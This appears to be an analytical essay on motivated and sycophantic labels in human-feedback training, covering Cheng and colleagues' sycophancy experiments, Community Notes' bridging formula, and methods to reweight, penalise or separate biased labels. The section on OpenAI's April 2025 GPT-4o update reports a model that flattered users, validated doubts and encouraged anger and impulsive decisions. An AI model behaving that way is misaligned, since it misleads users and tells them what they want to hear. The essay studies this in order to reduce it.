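People have a stake in advice about their own behaviour. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Each person was randomly assigned a version that treated their actions as justified or one that treated them as unjustified. Those who got the agreeing version rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

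In a companion experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict and each read a single AI verdict on it. Verdicts that agreed with the participant again scored about 9% higher. If a personal stake caused the preference, we might expect a larger gap for real conflicts. However, the experiments also differed in format, with a long chat in one and a short text in the other, and people who imagine themselves in a quarrel may start to take sides.

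The disagreeing chatbot may have partly deserved its lower ratings. Cheng and colleagues told it to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done, so it gave bad advice to anyone who had behaved reasonably. A balanced chatbot would have made a better comparison. Outsiders could also have rated the same conversations. If they saw a smaller difference in quality between the versions than the participants did, that would suggest the participants' ratings were affected by their stake in the conflict, or by something they knew about it and hadn't typed.

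Participants' comments suggest they were sincere. People described the agreeing chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the disagreeing one. They also came away more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. This resembles the illusion of objectivity that Kunda described, and if that is what happened, paying people to report honestly would change little. But they rated the advice after it had influenced them, and people whom a chatbot has persuaded that they were right will naturally think it judged well, whether or not they wanted to hear it.

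### Thumbs-up data at OpenAI

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage anger and impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the user ratings probably made the shift worse, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, copied in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

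OpenAI publicly linked users' thumbs ratings to a fault in a released system, which developers rarely do. Its account is fairly weak evidence about those ratings, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no comparison of the model with and without the thumbs data. Other changes in the update, including one to how the model used its memory of the user, may also have contributed to the fault.

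OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the model's sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, but a user trial can't expose a preference for flattery if the people in the trial share it. OpenAI's other tests also looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and the company released it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

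It is also debatable whether these labels were wrong. Users aren't asked whether an answer is accurate when they press the thumbs-up button, so a user who presses it because the chatbot made her feel better has reported her reaction correctly. Her label is misleading only if the developer treats it as a judgment of the answer's accuracy or of what is good for her in the long run.

### How Community Notes separates two kinds of support

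A thumbs-up usually comes from the only person who saw that answer, so a developer can't compare that person's reaction with anyone else's. In X's Community Notes programme, originally called Birdwatch, many people rate the same short text. Users write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other users rate how helpful the notes are. X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

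Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original method. It predicts each rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful, as

rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

- μ is how readily people rate notes as helpful in general.
- i(rater) is how lenient this rater is.
- i(note) is how helpful the note is beyond what leniency and viewpoint explain.
- f(rater) and f(note) are positions on a line, with zero in the middle. Their product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side, and negative when they are on opposite sides.

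The system infers raters' positions from their ratings alone, placing people who like the same notes close together. This provides an identity contrast without a questionnaire. The fitting procedure penalises large values five times more heavily for the i terms than for the f terms, which represent viewpoint. The model therefore explains ratings by viewpoint as far as it can, and a note gets a high i(note) only if raters with different positions like it. In the original system, a note needed an i(note) of at least 0.40 to be published.

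Suppose μ is 0.30, all raters are equally lenient, and their positions are either +1 or −1. The numbers are invented:

| Note | i(note) | f(note) | Predicted rating from +1 | Predicted rating from −1 | Average if 90% of raters are at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.77 |

Note B has the higher average only because most of its raters share its viewpoint. Note B would win a simple vote, but only Note A passes the threshold.

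Wojcik and colleagues tested the method in a survey of Twitter users. People who saw a note selected this way were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note. The reduction was 22% for notes selected by a simple rule requiring 84% of ratings to be positive. Support from both sides therefore seems to be a useful sign of quality, at least for notes of this kind.

*Birds of a feather don't fact-check each other* (Allen, Martel and Rand, 2022) found that users' partisanship predicted their judgments in Birdwatch far better than the content of the posts and notes did. Users tended to flag posts from the other side as misleading and to rate notes from their own side as helpful. Yet when professional fact-checkers examined 57 of the flagged posts, 86% were rated misleading by at least one of them, according to MIT Sloan. Partisanship may have influenced which posts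 people chose to check more than it distorted their verdicts. However, a rating from only one of several fact-checkers is weak confirmation, and the figure leaves out misleading posts that users did not flag because they liked them. Chatbot users also choose which answers to rate, so thumbs-up and thumbs-down data could likewise miss bad answers that users liked.

Since 2025, X has also let AI systems write notes, which people rate under the same rule. These ratings are human feedback on AI-written text, and i(note) could serve as a reward that excludes support tied to one viewpoint.

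### What the viewpoint term contains

The formula records only who tends to agree with whom. A motive that raters on one side share would show up in f(rater) × f(note), but so would a difference in values or an honest disagreement like Dana and Eli's.

What counts as a viewpoint also depends on how many dimensions the model has. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, fitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings and found that one dimension was too few. Adding a second reduced the prediction error by 6%, while a third reduced it by only 0.3%. They interpret the first dimension as left against right and the second as trust in institutions. To check that the second dimension didn't just reflect topic, they estimated raters' positions without using notes on COVID or Ukraine. Those positions still helped to predict how the same people rated notes on both subjects.

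Raters carry a consistent attitude from one topic to another, but that doesn't show why they hold it. One person may distrust health agencies because she has followed their mistakes, and another because their advice is inconvenient. The effect on publication is large either way. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that divided people least on the second line and 11.7% of those that divided them most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been accurate but unwelcome to people who distrust institutions, while others may have relied too heavily on official claims. It's impossible to tell which from the ratings, and Andreou and Sirivianos leave open whether such notes should appear.

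i(note) can also reflect raters' motives. If people on both sides rate a note as helpful because they enjoy seeing it embarrass an unpopular company, the system counts their ratings as shared support. The original system also dropped raters who had matched its provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time. Together with a rule about raters' own notes, this removed roughly half of all raters. The 66% threshold would have excluded careless and partisan raters, but also careful raters whose honest judgments were often in the minority.

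Even so, the same formula could help distinguish the two explanations for sycophantic labels. Suppose people with varied views all rate the same answers to prompts with false premises, and none of them wrote the prompts. If they reward agreement to support the user, raters on both sides will do it, and answers that agree with the user will get a higher i(note) than their accuracy deserves. If they reward agreement because they share the user's belief, only raters on one side will do it, and the effect will appear in the viewpoint term. Researchers would still need an experiment that varies raters' stake in the claim to tell whether those raters believe it or only want it to be true.

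## Should a value learner correct motivated labels or keep them?

Suppose a developer has good reason to think that tenants' labels lean towards answers in favour of rent caps, and that a motive explains part of the lean. The developer can correct the labels before training, leave them alone, or ask annotators a better question. The right choice depends on what the labels were for, which developers rarely state.

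### Three jobs an annotator can have

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that annotators might play. In the first, extension, they apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers don't have time to judge themselves. OpenAI's researchers took this approach in 2022. They wrote that they were aligning a model to their own preferences, and they screened out many annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

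The second is evidence, where annotators help designers learn something they don't know, such as whether a medicine's dosage is right or what a community believes or finds offensive. The third is authority, where annotators settle a question because of who they are, roughly as a legislature does. A lone annotator lacks this authority, but Coyne thinks a group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the designers agree to be bound by its decisions.

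A tenant's wish for a rent cap can shift her labels on both factual and value items. On a factual item, annotators choose which of two answers correctly reports a study of rent caps. On a value item, both answers are accurate, but one recommends a cap and the other advises against it, and annotators choose which advice the chatbot should give.

| Annotator's job | Her label on the factual item | Her label on the value item |
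|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | Overrule it if the designers disagree | Overrule it if the designers disagree |
| Give evidence about a fact | Discount it for the motive | Does not apply, as no fact settles the matter |
| Give evidence about the community's views | Keep it if she believes it | Keep it if she means it |
| Decide with authority | Does not apply, as a vote can't change what the study found | Keep it, unless someone paid her to vote that way |

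If labels are meant to extend the designers' own judgment, the designers can change any label they disagree with, without diagnosing a motive. If labels are evidence about a fact, a motivated label is like a reading from a scale that runs heavy. The designers should subtract the error if they know its size and trust the reading less if they don't. If they want to know what the community believes, a sincere motivated belief is part of the answer, and correcting it would make their estimate worse.

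If annotators' judgments carry authority, it matters where their motives come from. A tenant's stake in rents is a good reason to give her a say about rents, but a bonus from a landlords' association would be a bribe. Courts, by contrast, excuse jurors who have a stake in the case, because a jury also has to get the facts right. Coyne cites the philosopher David Estlund's view that jury verdicts are binding both because they track the truth and because the jurors were chosen at random. If annotators, like jurors, have to exercise authority and also get the facts right, their motives matter again.

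Coyne applies the authority model to whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Although the election has a correct answer, Coyne chooses this model because refusing raises questions of democratic legitimacy. But people who want to believe that the other candidate won would then have a vote on whether the chatbot may state the fact. It seems better to treat who won as a matter of evidence and let a representative panel decide how the chatbot should handle political arguments.

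### The case for correcting

The practical argument for correcting motivated labels is that training enlarges a lean that labellers share. In the earlier invented example, training on a 53 to 47 split multiplied the odds of the favoured kind of answer by 3.3.

Recruiting equal numbers of tenants and landlords would cancel a lean towards one side, but it would not remove sycophancy, as Shapira and colleagues explain. If annotators reward answers that agree with whoever wrote the prompt, tenants' and landlords' prompts both train the reward model to favour agreement. The chatbot then agrees with whichever side is asking, even though the dataset looks balanced.

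Factual labels also affect people who had no say in them. Someone who asks a chatbot what a study found wants an accurate answer, and gains nothing if the answer reflects what the people who trained the chatbot hoped the study would find.

Correcting labels might even serve the annotators. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, assume that people have true preferences which a bias can hide, and try to recover them. Their main example is the Linda problem. People read about a woman who cared about social justice as a student, and most judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. This is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and most people would presumably withdraw the answer once they saw why. A motivated annotator is less likely to welcome the correction.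 She may accept that her wishes can affect her reading in general and still dispute every particular case.

One reply is that a developer can limit amplification without changing the labels. If β, the penalty for drifting from the starting point, rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the same lean multiplies the odds by only 1.27. But the chatbot then also learns less of what is right in the labels. A better reply is that most of the case for correction concerns facts. The value item has no independent standard by which to call the tenant's label an error.

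### The case for keeping

Malka and Adelman argue that expressive answers are informative because the commitments that lead people to cheer for their side in a survey also lead them to act for it. They cite an experiment by Robbett and Matthews, who paid all their participants for correct answers to political questions. Some participants answered alone, while others voted in groups and earned the money only if the majority was right. The gap between the parties' answers was about 5 percentage points among people answering alone and about 13 among voters. A single vote rarely decides the result, so voters lose little by answering out of loyalty, as in a real election. On this view, paying people for accuracy makes their answers less like their behaviour outside the survey.

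Malka and Adelman also think people who give up one convenient belief usually find another. In work they review, partisans who accepted unwelcome news about the economy changed their minds about whether the government was responsible for economic conditions. Others read an unwelcome table correctly and then dismissed the evidence as not credible. Similarly, a tenant who has to admit that her favoured answer misreports a study may mark the other answer down for its tone. If a developer corrects only the accuracy labels, the bias may remain in the other labels.

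All this is good evidence that the commitment exists, but a label that predicts how someone votes can still be wrong about a study. Someone who knows a claim is false shouldn't count as believing it just because she acts as a believer would. If a value learner is meant to learn about her commitment, it should record it as a commitment rather than as a belief.

The argument is stronger for congenial inference, where the annotator sincerely believes the convenient answer. If she would reason the same way when choosing a candidate or reading the news, her ordinary label better reflects the judgments she makes in life, while a label given for an accuracy bonus better reflects the information she holds. A developer needs ordinary labels to predict how users will receive an answer, and labels given for a bonus to learn whether the answer is true.

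Correction also gives power to whoever does it. Coyne warns of developers who advertise outside judgment while keeping control, so that responsibility for harm seems to shift to people who never really made the decisions. A company that convened a representative panel and then used its own software to remove the panel's "motives" would come close to this. Leaving the labels alone favours whoever happens to be in the pool, so it isn't neutral either. But a developer can at least publish the rule for correction before seeing the labels, and apply it to every side.

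The last argument for leaving motivated labels uncorrected is that a wrong theory of someone's bias can do more damage than the bias. Research on reward inference supports this only in part. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in simulations that treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy can mislead a learner so badly that it would do better to ignore her behaviour. Ordinary reward modelling makes the same assumption, so their result counts against leaving the labels uncorrected. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) showed that a small error in the model of a person can, in the worst case, cause an arbitrarily large error about what she wants. Under milder assumptions, the error about what she wants grows only in proportion to the error in the model.

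If a motive adds m to the log-odds of a choice, subtracting a correction improves the result only if the correction is between zero and 2m. In the invented tenant and landlord data, the motive could account for between 0% and 94% of the 1.62 gap, or up to 1.53. A developer who subtracts 1.53 when the motive added only 0.3 replaces an error of 0.3 with an error of 1.23 in the opposite direction. Subtracting 0.5 would be safer, since it helps whenever the motive added more than 0.25. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that no number of labels can determine how much the motive added.

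### Lowering the weight of suspect labels

A developer who does correct labels can reduce their influence instead of reversing them. The Bradley–Terry formula treats every choice as equally reliable. A more general version multiplies the score gap by a rationality parameter, here written ρ:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−ρ × (r(A) − r(B))))

With ρ at 1, this is the usual formula. With ρ near 0, the choice is almost a coin flip, so it carries little information about the scores. Horter and colleagues give each label its own value:

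ρ = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

- D is a language model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the chance that the annotator's choice reflects a bias.
- θ is the level of suspicion at which ρ falls to one half.
- k is how sharply ρ falls around that level.

With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a label with D = 0.2 gets a ρ of 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05. If three annotators choose a biased answer and one chooses a sound answer, ordinary training puts the biased answer ahead by 1.10. With these weights, the sound answer leads by about 2.6 because the language model's assessment outweighs the three-to-one majority.

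Horter and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions designed to trigger known cognitive biases, such as relying too heavily on the first figure one hears. Instead of collecting human labels, the researchers paired each correct answer with a biased one and, in the main test, marked the biased one as preferred three times out of four. On the larger of two datasets, a model trained on these labels in the usual way answered correctly about 2% of the time. With reweighting, the model answered correctly 67.6% of the time, up from 42.4% before this training. Its score on a general test of truthfulness hardly changed.

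Most of the improvement depended on how well the language model acting as judge could detect each kind of bias. For the kinds it spotted more than 85% of the time, reweighting raised accuracy by over 80 percentage points. For the four kinds on which it was close to guessing, the gain was at most one point. The researchers also used 20 checked examples of each bias to find where the judge was consistently wrong, and reversed its verdicts there. A developer could produce such examples for misreported studies by planting errors, but nobody could produce them for the question of whether a city should cap rents.

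The researchers also added random noise to the judge's scores until its accuracy fell from 83% to 57%, and calculated that the weights would still do more good than harm. They didn't retrain a model on the noisy scores, and random noise is easier to handle than a consistent bias, which would replace the annotators' bias with the judge's own. That is a real possibility, since party names swayed the language models that Vallejo Vera and Driggers tested more than they swayed people.

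If every label on a pair looks equally suspect and the formula is taken literally, lowering ρ also increases the inferred difference in quality instead of discounting the labels. This is because noisier judges would be expected to split more evenly, so the same majority implies a larger gap. An 80% majority implies a gap of 1.39 when ρ is 1 and 2.77 when ρ is 0.5. A developer can avoid this by giving each label less weight in the training loss, but even then, the method can recover a view only if some annotators expressed it by choosing the other answer.

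Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people say risks being paternalistic. They respond that they intervene only where decades of experiments show that people choose less rationally. Correcting motivated labels lacks similar support, because psychologists still disagree about what an unbiased reader of political evidence would do.

### When the flag is wrong

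At its worst, reweighting can silence the annotators who know the most. Suppose 100 annotators judge which of two answers better describes how a city's rent cap works in practice. In answer A, landlords often get round the cap by charging extra fees, and in answer B, they rarely do. Answer A is right, and the tenants among the annotators know it because they pay the fees.

| Annotators | Choose A | Choose B |
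|---|---|---|
| 20 tenants | 18 | 2 |
| 80 others | 36 | 44 |
| Everyone | 54 | 46 |
| Everyone, with the 18 flagged labels at a twentieth of their weight | 36.9 | 46 |

Before any correction, the pool favors A, the right answer, by a small margin. But A suits the tenants, and 90% of them chose it, compared with 45% of the others, so a check for motivated labels flags the 18 tenants who chose A. Removing their labels cuts A's share to 44% and turns its lead of 0.16 into a deficit of 0.22. With β at 0.1, training on the full pool would have multiplied the odds of A-type answers by five, while training on the remaining labels divides them by nine. A statistician who knew how often each group was right would have given the tenants' labels the most weight.

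Several of the tests described earlier would have made this mistake more likely. The tenants differ from other annotators on the contested item, answer like them on neutral items and are consistent when they see the pair again, as a motivated group would be. An accuracy bonus would have been more informative, because tenants who know about the fees would keep choosing A and expect to earn the bonus. But tenants who were sincerely mistaken would do the same, so continuing to choose A doesn't prove that they know about the fees.

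False flags can easily outnumber correct ones. If a tenth of all labels are motivated, and a check catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the rest, then 1,000 labels produce 80 correct flags and 90 false ones. The false flags would also be spread unevenly, because a check that looks for groups with unusual answers will mostly catch groups with unusual experience. In a related point about diversity, Coyne argues that people in a particular position are often the only ones who can foresee how something will harm them.

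Before lowering any weights, a developer could ask experts with no stake in the outcome to check a random sample of flagged labels. A sample of 100 would estimate how often flagged labels are right to within about 10 percentage points. If they are right as often as unflagged labels on similar pairs, the flag is not identifying bad evidence and the developer should drop it. Experts have nothing to check on value items, so lowering weights there would take away a flagged minority's votes. Filtering out whole annotators carries the same risk. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the choice of which annotators to keep changes which requests count as harmful.

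### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that leaves the labels alone and changes the score the chatbot receives in training. On prompts that contain a false claim, answers that endorse the claim lose a fixed amount, λ:

corrected score = r − λ × (1 if the answer endorses the false claim, 0 if it doesn't)

λ = β × log(M₁ / M₀), or zero if that is negative

M₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the untrained chatbot's endorsing answers, and M₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. Suppose the untrained chatbot endorses a false claim 30% of the time, β is 0.1, and every endorsing answer scores 0.24 higher than every correcting one. Without λ, training would raise endorsement to 83%. In this simple case λ is 0.24, which cancels the advantage and keeps endorsement at 30%.

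The exponentials matter when scores vary. Suppose all correcting answers score 0.3, while half the endorsing answers score 0 and half score 0.5. Endorsing answers average only 0.25, but training would still raise endorsement from 30% to 61% because it weights the highest-scoring answers so heavily. The formula gives a λ of 0.13, which again holds endorsement at 30%.

Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all ways to stop endorsement of falsehoods from rising, this penalty changes the trained chatbot least. The chatbot keeps whatever else it learned from the labels, such as which corrections people find clear. The penalty also doesn't require diagnosing labelers' motives, which is a considerable advantage because motives are so hard to diagnose. But it only prevents an increase, so a chatbot that endorsed falsehoods 30% of the time before training will still do so afterwards.

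Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take too much computation, so they suggest a single value for all prompts. This keeps average endorsement steady, though it can still rise on some prompts and fall on others. They didn't test the penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward when choosing the best of several answers.

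The method depends on a detector that can tell when an answer endorses a claim, which is often unclear. An answer might never say that the user is right but mention only the studies that favour the user's view. Training would push the chatbot towards whatever kinds of endorsement the detector misses. Someone also has to list the false claims. If a true claim is listed by mistake, the penalty discourages the chatbot from confirming it, even if well-informed annotators strongly preferred answers that did. The value item involves no false claim, so the penalty should not be applied to it.

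### Modelling groups separately

A developer can also stop pooling the labels. In "jury learning", which Coyne discusses, Gordon and colleagues (2022) model every annotator in a dataset and let the developer choose which people or groups should decide, and in what proportions. In the invented data above, 80% of tenants and 40% of landlords chose the answer favouring rent caps. A jury split evenly between them would choose it 60% of the time, and a jury of nine tenants and three landlords 70%.

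This doesn't remove any motives, but it makes the developer state whose judgment counts. With ordinary pooling, that depends on who was recruited. It would also have preserved the tenants' knowledge of the extra fees, as long as someone looked at their results separately. It suits value items better than factual ones, because a chatbot that gives tenants and landlords different advice may be serving both, but if it gives them different accounts of the same study, it is misleading at least one of them.

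Ramesh and colleagues (2024) train a single model that gives priority to the groups it currently serves worst. Coyne reads this as a form of authority, since Ramesh and colleagues defend it on grounds of equality. The method has a weakness if labels are motivated, because a group can look badly served when its members have unusual needs, when they label carelessly, or when they have learned that extreme labels get more weight in training.

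Groups are also hard to define, and a jury balanced by age and race may still be badly skewed in its members' beliefs about rents.

### Asking about belief and wish separately

The choice between correcting motivated labels and keeping them arises partly because a single label reflects both whether an annotator agrees with a text and whether she thinks it is accurate. A developer could ask these as two separate questions. A tenant who supports rent caps could then say so in her answer about agreement, and would have less reason to express that support in her answer about accuracy.

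Survey researchers call this asking the unasked question. A diner who loved the food but hated the service may rate the food low if the survey asks only about food. Asking about the service first should make the food rating more accurate. *Less Partisan but No More Competent*, Graham and Yair's summary of their 2025 article, describes four experiments on this idea with 10,614 people in the United States and Israel. Participants sorted political statements into facts and opinions, and people tend to call statements they agree with "facts" in this task. Some participants first said whether they agreed with each statement or whether it was accurate.

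The extra question narrowed the gap between political opponents in all four experiments, significantly in three. Graham and Yair estimate that expressive responding inflated the gap by 50–60% in the United States and about 30% in Israel. If "inflated" means relative to the narrower gap, the extra question removed roughly a third of the American gap and a quarter of the Israeli one. An accuracy bonus removes about a third of partisan gaps on average, so the extra question did about as well without the expense of bonuses.

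However, people did not become significantly better at telling facts from opinions. Graham and Yair attribute this to the extra question removing two kinds of insincere answer. Some people had known the right answer but given the wrong one to make a point. Others had been right only by luck, because the answer that suited their side happened to be correct. A developer should therefore expect this method to make labels less one-sided, but not necessarily more accurate.

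The result may not carry over to preference labels, because nobody in these experiments rated the accuracy of a chatbot's answer after saying whether they agreed with it. The average effect was also small, about 2 points on a 100-point scale across a dozen American studies that used some version of the unasked question, and it varied a good deal. The first question probably has to match what people want to express. For a text about rent caps, "Would you like your city to cap rents?" might work better than a general question about agreement. The first question may also work by clarifying what the second one means, which would be a problem for a researcher trying to isolate a motive but useful to a developer.

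Asking two questions also can't help when annotators already believe what they wish were true. Graham and Yair (2022), in *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, tested whether Americans who said that fraud had decided the 2020 election meant it. They encouraged honesty, let people express related feelings, and offered bets on predictions that followed from the claim. Nearly everyone who endorsed the claim seemed to believe it. PsyPost reports a similar conclusion from Graham's experiment on views of the economy after Trump's later election win, in which some people could earn $2 for guessing an official figure before its release. Rholes and Wabitsch, by contrast, found that financial incentives changed inflation forecasts a lot, so how often people answer sincerely seems to depend on the topic. On the most divisive claims, a developer should probably assume that annotators mean what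 they say, and rely on fact-checking for accuracy.

When the two questions get different answers, the developer can train a separate reward model on each. Suppose answer A recommends a rent cap and misreports a study, while answer B advises against a cap and reports the study correctly. Of 100 annotators, 70 agree more with A, but only 42 think it more accurate. The agreement model scores A 0.85 higher than B, and the accuracy model scores B 0.32 higher than A. If the developer takes a weighted average of the two scores, B wins only when accuracy has more than 72% of the weight.

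Somebody still has to choose that weight. Coyne, who also recommends separate training for separate qualities, admits this and suggests asking again whether the designers, the evidence or a representative panel should decide. But much of the conflict disappears if the chatbot can write a third answer that recommends a cap and reports the study correctly, because that answer would score well with both models. A single "Which is better?" label on A and B gives much less indication that people want such an answer, because the tenant who picked A had no way to say that she liked the advice but not the error.

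The two questions also require different annotators. For accuracy, the developer needs people who can check a study. It can pay them for correct answers and test them on planted errors. For agreement, the developer needs a representative sample of the people the chatbot's advice will affect, and it has no reason to remove anyone for disagreeing with the rest.
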